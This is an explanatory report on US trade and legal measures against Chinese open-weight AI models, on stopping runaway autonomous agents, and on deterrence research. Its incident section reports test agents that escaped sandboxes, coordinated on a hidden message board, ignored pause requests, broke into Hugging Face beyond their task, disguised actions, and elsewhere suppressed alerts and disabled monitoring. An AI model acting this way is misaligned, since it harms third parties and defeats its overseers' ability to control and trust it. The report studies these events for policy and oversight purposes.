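Hugging Face can delete a model from its servers, but it can't stop a developer from publishing the next one. In 2026 the most capable open-weight models came from Chinese companies, which American courts would struggle to reach. The US government has therefore turned to trade law, which it can use against the developer, the published model files, or the supply of chips for training the next model. By December 2026 it had acted most on the chips and very little on the files.

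### Sanctions and the Entity List

ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that Treasury sanctions could restrict Americans' dealings with a Chinese AI company, while a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts exports to it. If the Treasury sanctioned a developer, an American firm could no longer pay for its hosted service or sign a contract with it. If the developer were only on the Entity List, the firm could still do both, but a chip maker would need a licence to sell the developer controlled chips. Cremean (2026) places the Entity List among the "catch-all" controls in US export law, which depend on who will receive the goods or how they will use them.

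Sanctions and export controls are both poorly suited to a published file. Export controls mainly cover what leaves the United States, not a Chinese model that an American downloads. Even the American export rule written for model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), controlled only the weights of certain advanced closed models and excluded open-weight models. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exclusion for published weights left most open-source AI development outside the controls. But a licence requirement would have been hard to apply, because a developer that puts a file on a public repository can't choose which countries it goes to.

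BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it removed the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A White House executive order of June 2026 also states that it does not authorise mandatory licences for releasing AI models, as ComplexDiscovery notes.

| Measure | Who has to comply | What they must stop doing | Status |
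|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions on a developer | Americans, and foreign firms that fear US penalties | Paying the developer or making contracts with it | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Entity List entry for a developer | Sellers of controlled American goods and technology | Supplying the developer without a licence | In force for Z.ai |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | US companies that host the models | Offering the models, or else risking liability | Reportedly considered in July 2026 |
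| Licences for chips behind rented computing power | Sellers and owners of advanced American chips | Supplying chips, without a licence, for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | In force since 19 November 2026 |

None of these measures would require a private user who already has a model to delete it.

### How Z.ai fared on the Entity List

Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is the best test case so far of how being placed on the Entity List affects an open-weight developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, points out that Z.ai was on the list when it published GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

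The listing did not keep Z.ai's models from Americans. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model without asking. Hugging Face's security staff were using it by July. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models up to four times as large.

Some of Z.ai's Chinese rivals were not on the list, which allows a rough comparison. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. That same month, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked above every other open-weight model, including DeepSeek's, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The listing had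 evidently not pushed Z.ai behind its rivals, though it may have raised the company's costs, and Z.ai might have been further ahead without it. The comparison also can't measure any effect on access to the best chips, because the United States already barred their sale to all Chinese firms, listed or not.

Z.ai did fall behind schedule later in the year. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source partly blamed the delay on American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The same source thought new American restrictions on computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both causes are separate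 from Z.ai's Entity List entry, because American AI companies built the defences themselves and the new restrictions apply to every Chinese company.

### The threats against Moonshot

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models in tests. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 27 July, so for eleven days American pressure might still have persuaded the company to withhold them.

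On 20 July Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a complete ban on open models from China, though officials soon distanced themselves from the report. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine whether Chinese developers had stolen from American ones. If they had, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Bessent said Entity List entries were also possible. The administration was reportedly weighing an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

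Moonshot published the weights anyway. The threat gave it little reason to hold them back, because Bessent had tied sanctions to how Moonshot trained K3, and the training was already over. A threat to punish the release itself might have been more effective, but the administration was also saying it supported open-source models.

Whether Moonshot copied Fable is still in dispute. A Moonshot executive denied accusations of distillation the day before Kratsios's post and credited K3's gains to its own architecture. Several AI researchers told CNN that they doubted Moonshot had had enough time, ComplexDiscovery reports. Because of the June order against Anthropic, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3, and Moonshot must have finished training some time before the announcement. The timing doesn't rule out smaller-scale copying, or copying from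 earlier American models.

American companies mostly opposed broad restrictions. Nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump on 22 July asking him not to ban Chinese open-weight models. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter against "premature restrictions on open models". It had 77 signatories within days and more than 230 later, by Lawfare's count. Many signatories had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and many startups depend on cheap models. Financial interest explains less well why OpenAI and Google also signed, since they make their money from closed models.

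Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He did not ask the government to pursue the model file itself, even though Anthropic was the alleged victim of theft.

Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to add Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. At the end of July, sanctions and listings over distillation were still threats, according to ComplexDiscovery, though BIS was reportedly investigating how Moonshot had obtained its chips. The broad measure that followed in November concerned chips and did not depend on proof of copying.

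### American companies that run Chinese models

Four months after the threats, the House committees' report described how far Chinese models had spread in American business. The committees' Republican chairmen had obtained documents from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on one of Moonshot's models. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised Moonshot's model.

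Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with any Chinese developer and had not paid any of them. Sanctions on those developers would not have stopped any payments or ended any contracts at either company.

The chairmen warn that removing Chinese models later could take years and cost billions of dollars. They base this on experience with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models are harder to trace than radios, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

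The comparison is convincing about finding the models but less so about replacing them. A work crew has to visit every radio tower, while an engineer can often switch an app to another model from a desk. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash also have many engineers, whereas a small firm that bought software from a supplier may not know that it contains a Chinese model. The supplier may not know either if it started from somebody else's modified copy. The chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would deal with this part of the problem.

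Another obstacle is that, by the chairmen's own account, no American developer yet offered a downloadable model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. If that is right, an early ban would have left many companies with worse or more expensive tools. This gap also explains why the report emphasizes building American alternatives so heavily.

### Computing power rented abroad

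American export controls could stop a Chinese company from importing Nvidia's best chips, but for years they did not stop a data centre in another country from buying the same chips and renting their computing power to that company over the internet. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules did not cover cloud computing. BIS confirmed this view in 2014.

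The gap complicates the second accusation against Moonshot. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", in breach of export rules. The GB300 is one of the Nvidia products barred from sale to Chinese firms. Moonshot probably did break the rules if it bought restricted servers, but it may not have if it only rented time on another company's machines. The November rule makes assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements like this, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

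The Bureau of Industry and Security says its new rule brings remote access closer to the controls on shipping chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that advanced American chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

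The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A company could serve a large model to many customers with 760 H100s, but it would struggle to train a leading one. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the European Union presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The export rule also counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't train one model across several smaller sites.

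Foreign data centres have a reason to obey even if no American court can reach them. Those that already provided Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", which might prevent them from buying the next generation of chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer qualifies as a company headquartered in the United States.

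There were early signs that the rule was working. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres had begun sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, although rents can fall for other reasons.

Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times also said that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. That is the worst case, since the rule still allows smaller amounts of computing and BIS can grant licences. The sources' motives are unknown, and people close to a Chinese developer might exaggerate the damage to discourage further controls or play it down to reassure investors.

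### Whether controls push users abroad

Supporters of controls can point out that most users reach large models through a few companies, and that such companies readily obey clear rules. Two large companies that connected the Tornado Cash website to Ethereum cut it off by the day after the Treasury announced its sanctions. The largest repository and the main cloud companies are American, so an order on hosting could make K3 much less convenient to use within days.

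Opponents answer that users and developers would go elsewhere. Lawfare cites the June order against Anthropic as an example. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any business could run without regard to borders. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Qwen. Both projects must have been well under way before the order, since nobody trains and releases a model in a day. The order helped Z.ai advertise its model, but showing that it also drove users abroad would require figures on how many customers switched and whether they came back once Fable 5 returned.

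A hosting ban would probably cause more displacement than the June order did, because foreign companies could offer exactly the same model. K3 can run without American chips. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released the weights, Alibaba's cloud unit said its chips were compatible with the model, and a platform based on Huawei's chips had also adapted to it. A customer in Brazil could easily switch to a Chinese host, but an American bank would be more reluctant to send its customers' data there and would probably choose another model. The ban would mostly change what Americans use, so it would help protect American networks but fail to keep a dangerous model from criminals.

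The same objection applies less to controls on chips. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which criticises the June order, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because officials can track goods by serial number. They can track chips this way, but not weights. Just Security is more doubtful, arguing that controls may gain time but can't decide who leads in AI once models spread openly. The two views are compatible, since a temporary delay can still be useful. Its usefulness depends on whether defenders use the extra months to fix the flaws that the next model would find.

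### Existing copies, later versions and business use

No American measure has so far restricted existing copies. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face carried more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that a user can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing, and neither a listing nor a sanction changes that cost. Some copies are also outside any host's control. One Chinese military project described in the House report called for models from four developers on a network cut off from the internet. Once users have copies on such a network, measures against developers or American hosts cannot stop them from using the models.

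Sanctions and export controls can affect later versions more, because the developer still has to train them. If the chip rule delayed every leading open-weight developer by another six months, and hosted models kept improving at the same pace, the gap between the two on cyber tasks, which the British AI Security Institute estimates at four to seven months, would grow to between 10 and 13 months. One strong developer with enough chips, Chinese or not, could undo much of that increase by publishing its weights. Beijing may have more control over future releases than Washington. Uren reports that the Chinese government was considering its own export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. A Chinese order to keep the next model closed would work better than any American sanction, for as long as the weights didn't leak.

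The effect of sanctions on business use depends largely on the licence that comes with the weights. K3's licence requires companies that earn large revenues by selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a big American inference provider could not sign or renew that agreement, so it would have to drop K3 or break the licence. GLM-5.2's licence requires no such agreement, so sanctions on Z.ai would leave the provider much freer to keep offering that model. Chinese developers are moving towards stricter terms for large commercial users, which will bring them more income but also make sanctions against them more effective.

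As a customer, the government can also influence which models businesses use. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Contractors would have to check which models they run to keep their contracts, and the government would not need to find or delete any files. Companies without federal contracts and people who run the same models at home could carry on as before.

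## What incident reports show about stopping autonomous agents

Unlike a file of weights, an agent has to keep running, which requires a model, a machine and usually credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give access to other services). It also needs money, unless somebody else is paying for the computing.

Few incidents show what happens when someone takes these things away from an agent that is out of control. The most detailed record is of agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. Police have much more experience with botnets, which resemble an agent that has spread to other people's computers.

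### What a running agent needs

Who can stop an agent depends mainly on where its model runs. Even a provider's refusal to serve the agent may not stop it if its program can switch to another model.

| What the agent needs | Hosted model | Downloaded weights on a rented server | Downloaded weights on hijacked computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider can refuse its requests | Nobody can withdraw it | Nobody can withdraw it |
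| Machine | The machine's owner can switch it off | The hosting company can switch it off | Each computer's owner can remove the program, if they notice it |
| Credentials | The services that issued them can cancel them | The services that issued them can cancel them | The services that issued them can cancel them |
| Money | The provider can close an account that doesn't pay | The hosting company can stop the server when a bill goes unpaid | The agent pays nobody for computing |

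Few home computers can run a large model at a useful speed. An agent that spread through hijacked home computers would therefore have to use a weaker model, or keep only its small controlling program on each one and send requests to a large model elsewhere. In the second case, enforcers could look for the machine that runs the large model.

### Removing programs from hijacked computers

Most botnets have a central point of this kind. A malicious program infects thousands of computers, usually without their owners noticing, and each copy regularly contacts a command server for instructions. If police take over the server, they can send their own instructions, including one to delete the program.

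In August 2023, the FBI disrupted Qakbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into their victims' computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the FBI gained access to the botnet's servers and identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to be infected. It then redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which instructed the infected machines to download an uninstaller. Krebs on Security (2023), a security news site, reported that the operation removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of machines. The larger number probably includes many computers whose owners had already removed the program, so the gap between the two doesn't mean that the uninstaller mostly failed.

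The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but the people behind Qakbot were free to start again. A US prosecutor had said the seizures would prevent the botnet from coming back, but Lyons reported in The Register, a technology news site, that it was back three months later. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice charged the group's alleged leader. It alleges that after the takedown the group flooded companies with spam and tricked their employees into granting access, and that such attacks continued until at least January 2025. A court filing (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) describes these as means "other than the Qakbot botnet". The operation may therefore have done more lasting damage to the botnet than its quick return suggests, even though the group carried on.

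Removing PlugX took longer. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used it to spy on governments, businesses and dissidents. The French security company Sekoia discovered the command server in September 2023, and French police had taken control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX already contained a command to delete itself, which the FBI tested to make sure it didn't interfere with anything else on a computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States between August 2024 and January 2025. The FBI then notified the owners through their internet providers.

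Police need legal authority to change something on a stranger's computer. The FBI obtained nine warrants to delete the PlugX malware. Its application, which the U.S. Department of Justice published, relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The rule lets a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. The FBI treated the malware as an instrument of the crime that it could seize by deleting.

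The same rule could probably cover an AI agent that had broken into people's computers, but it wouldn't cover a stripped model that someone had chosen to install, because nobody has hacked that computer.

The technical part would be harder to repeat against an autonomous agent. Both programs followed instructions from whoever controlled the command server. An agent whose weights are stored on the machine it runs on can choose its next step without contacting anyone, and its author may not have included a command to delete it. Police would then have to find another way into each machine.

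### How the Hugging Face break-in ended

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them away from one another and the internet. It had also reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, discovered a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages came from a set of 198 that none of its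 models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on such tasks, and no person told them to attack another company.

The agents got into Hugging Face by using login credentials that its users had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws that nobody had yet reported. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

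Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine ones, and that a combination of warnings revealed the break-in. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did all this without knowing who was responsible, or whether the agents were using a hosted model or an open-weight one.

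KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, may give Hugging Face slightly too much credit by saying it shut down the intrusion on its own. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't establish, and that the attack wound down afterwards. But agents were still active in Hugging Face's code on 13 July, so the company's response probably mattered.

OpenAI owned the model, the machines and the accounts, so it could have stopped the agents at any time. Its two reports show how long it took to stop them.

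| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test, but on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the system that hosts the message board offline and cancels the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests; agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
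| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, cut off internet access and make the connection to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work with this family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version that it had missed |

More than three weeks passed between the June alert and the decision to stop the tests. The responders in June had found that agents were using the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant this was. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says its monitoring for released models would have detected the attack, but the tests ran without it. The alert that led to the shutdown concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

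The companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the network name of an OpenAI system.

Stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Responders therefore need to cancel credentials even after an agent has stopped running, because the next agent can use them.

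The agents had also gained control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company. But the models controlling the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the agents even when they were working through other companies' machines. If the agents had copied the model's weights to a server elsewhere, none of OpenAI's measures would have stopped that copy. OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage after the incident. It also warned that other companies' models, including open ones, would soon have similar abilities.

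The message board was in some ways like a botnet's command server. Agents used it to divide up work, and they developed conventions for telling one another to wait or stop. One agent paused because it recognised that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but it resumed after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. In principle, an investigator who controlled such a board could post instructions to stop, but agents might ignore them. One agent complained on the board that others had ignored requests to pause. OpenAI removed the board, but agents built another a few days later, as soon as the tests resumed.

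Payment measures would have been useless in this case, because OpenAI was paying for all the computing.

### California's case against OpenAI

Criminal hacking law fits these events badly. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence requires a person to hack a website knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. A court can't try the agents themselves, although METR found that some of them recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

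State governments turned to civil law instead. In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California also served a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

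*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes two legal grounds for the suit. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and unlawful business practices. California alleges, among other things, that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards. The other is public nuisance, a doctrine governments have long used against conduct that endangers a whole community, such as pollution. Neither ground requires California to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

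The state argues instead that the attack was foreseeable. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. OpenAI's own account of the June alert gives this argument some support. OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

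The nuisance claim may be harder to win because the known damage from the attack fell on a few companies, not on the general public. California responds that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure and institutions at risk.

California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones and repay money that people and organisations lost. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would come to about $200,000. If it instead counted each user OpenAI had misled, a million such users would bring the penalties to $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the penalties, because it would apply to future tests.

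This legal theory depends on a company having run the agents and decided how to contain them. A developer that only published weights did neither, so the theory would apply poorly to it. If an unknown person had run the same attack with downloaded weights, California would first have had to find that person.

### Agents with no operator

OpenAI's agents were acting without human direction, but the company could switch them off and a state could sue it. Qakbot and PlugX also had operators whom investigators eventually identified. The large incidents so far therefore provide little evidence about an agent that keeps running on downloaded weights after its owner has abandoned it.

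Incident reports also cover only what somebody noticed. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine because the agents were attacking its systems. An agent that quietly earned enough to pay for its server without attacking anyone would give people little reason to report it. Companies can fail to notice their own agents too. Boone reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

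Even the METR investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to the company's models. It has since urged investigators to study whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

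OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts but, according to California's complaint, answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Developer liability and sanctions would do little to stop an agent that has no operator, because the people facing them can't switch it off. But the agent's suppliers can still act without knowing who started it, as Hugging Face did when it removed the July agents from its servers. Any company that runs the agent's model, rents it a server or issued its credentials can cut it off, and the issuer of a stablecoin it holds can freeze that part of its money. If the agent has spread to hijacked computers, police may be able to get warrants to delete it from them, like those used against the PlugX malware.

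Removing an agent like this might also have a more lasting effect than the Qakbot operation did, because no gang would be left to rebuild it. However, anyone with the same weights and controlling program could start another.

Speed becomes critical if the agent can start new copies of itself:

copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 − share shut down) × (1 + new copies that each survivor starts)

In a hypothetical example, an agent has 100 copies, and each copy that survives the day starts two more. If enforcers shut down 60% of the copies each day, 40 survive and the total rises to 120. If they shut down 70%, 30 survive and the total falls to 90. Enforcers have to remove more than two thirds of the copies every day to reduce the total. The FBI avoided this problem in the Qakbot operation because it could send the uninstaller to many machines at once. Hosting companies that found copies one at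 a time would struggle to do the same unless they shared what they learned.

Enforcers can also slow the growth by making new machines harder to get. If each survivor could start only one new copy a day, shutting down 60% would shrink the total from 100 to 80. Hosting companies could check new customers more carefully, and owners of vulnerable computers could install security updates. In July, the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

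## Whether penalties and warnings deter users and developers

Most of the enforcement measures work partly by making people expect a penalty. The effect differs between casual users, determined offenders, and the developers and operators who supply them. Randomised experiments show that a short warning can turn many casual visitors away from a website. The evidence on determined offenders is more limited, and the evidence on software developers comes mostly from campaigners and commentators.

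### Likelihood and severity

In *Deterrence*, a review of research on police and prisons, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that a higher chance of arrest deters people, but adding years to an already long sentence does little or nothing to deter them. This differs from the deterrence formula, in which doubling a fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of having to pay it.

A review published by NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important factor in deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity. In Florida, offenders face much heavier penalties from the age of 18, when adult courts take over, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar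 people with one such conviction, a moderate effect for such a large threat. In an experiment, people who owed court fines responded strongly to a likely and imminent threat of even a short time in jail.

Nagin divides the likelihood of punishment into steps:

chance of punishment = chance of arrest × chance of prosecution after arrest × chance of conviction after prosecution × chance of a penalty after conviction

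Nearly all the evidence for deterrence concerns the first step, identifying the offender, which is also the step least likely to succeed online. Suppose police identify one in 1,000 people who anonymously upload models with their safeguards removed, and half of those identified make it through the other three steps to punishment. An uploader then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being punished, and doubling the maximum sentence doesn't change that chance.

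Nagin believes police deter crime mainly by being visible. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Misusing an AI model at home is more like fraud than robbery, because no patrol could see it. The closest online equivalent to a visible police officer may be a warning that appears while someone is looking for illegal material.

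Publicity about punishment does not seem to be a reliable deterrent. Collier and colleagues found that court cases against booter operators had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Attacks did not fall significantly after a young British operator received a 24-month sentence in April 2017. They did fall after two later cases, in December 2017 and October 2018, in which the defendants avoided prison. Other events around those dates may explain the falls, but the cases do not support the idea that harsher sentences deter more.

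### Warnings to casual users

Prichard, a law professor at the University of Tasmania, and several colleagues ran two experiments on a real fitness website they had built for young Australian men. In the first (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*), they advertised a fake pornography site that claimed to show women just above the legal age. They used this as a stand-in for child abuse material for legal and ethical reasons. They randomly sent the 419 people who clicked either straight to the site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first, and counted how many tried to enter.

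In the second experiment, which involved 528 people, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman (*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*).

| Experiment | Message | People | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No warning | 100 | 73% |
| First | Police may trace users' internet addresses | 81 | About 50% |
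| First | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| Second | No warning | 102 | 60% |
| Second | Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| Second | The same text, with an animation of an arrest | 249 | 38% |

In the first experiment, 27 of every 100 people turned back even without a warning. The warning about arrest turned back another 25, or about a third of those who would otherwise have tried to enter. Warnings about harm to viewers and to the women shown worked less well than the legal warnings. In the second experiment, the text warning had a slightly smaller effect than the arrest warning had in the first. The animated version did slightly better than the text, but the difference could be due to chance.

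This is the best evidence on deterrence for any of the three groups, because participants were randomly assigned to see a warning or not. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates research on crime prevention, gives the method its "effective" rating. However, the experiments measured only one click, and someone who turned back could then have opened another pornography site. The participants were also visiting a fitness site when they happened to click on an advertisement. People already searching for a tool to make fake nude images of a classmate may be harder to deter.

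A much larger trial is less conclusive. In February 2021 the pornography site Pornhub began showing a warning to British users whose searches suggested an interest in child abuse material. A year later it added a chatbot that directed them to confidential help. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) report in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that the site displayed 4.4 million warnings and that such searches declined over time. Most visitors who triggered one warning did not appear to search for the material again.

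The evaluation says the warnings had a clear deterrent effect, but it covered only one site and had no figures from before they began. Some users may have searched elsewhere or used words that didn't trigger the warning. The chatbot offering help appeared about 2.8 million times but received only 1,656 requests for more information.

Search engines could test the same idea on AI nudify sites, because a quarter of visits to the largest ones come from search results. They could show a legal warning to a random half of the people searching for these sites and compare what the two groups do next.

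### Police adverts aimed at buyers of online attacks

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. They explained that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Americans did not see them, so Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index that set both countries to 100 in June 2016. In 2017 the British trend line had a slope of 3.2 and the American one 5.3. During the campaign the British slope fell to −0.1, while the American slope rose to 6.8. The method used for the British piracy blocks gives the effect on the slope:

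(−0.1 − 3.2) − (6.8 − 5.3) = −4.8

In other words, British attacks stopped growing while American attacks grew faster. British attacks began rising again about two months after the campaign ended.

A larger study did not confirm this success. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven national campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, using six countries without ads for comparison. Five campaigns had no clear effect. Attacks fell by 36% during Portugal's campaign and rose by 30% during one in the Netherlands. The rise is more likely to be noise than a result of the ads, and the Portuguese fall could be noise too. Even if no campaign had any effect, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of the seven would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

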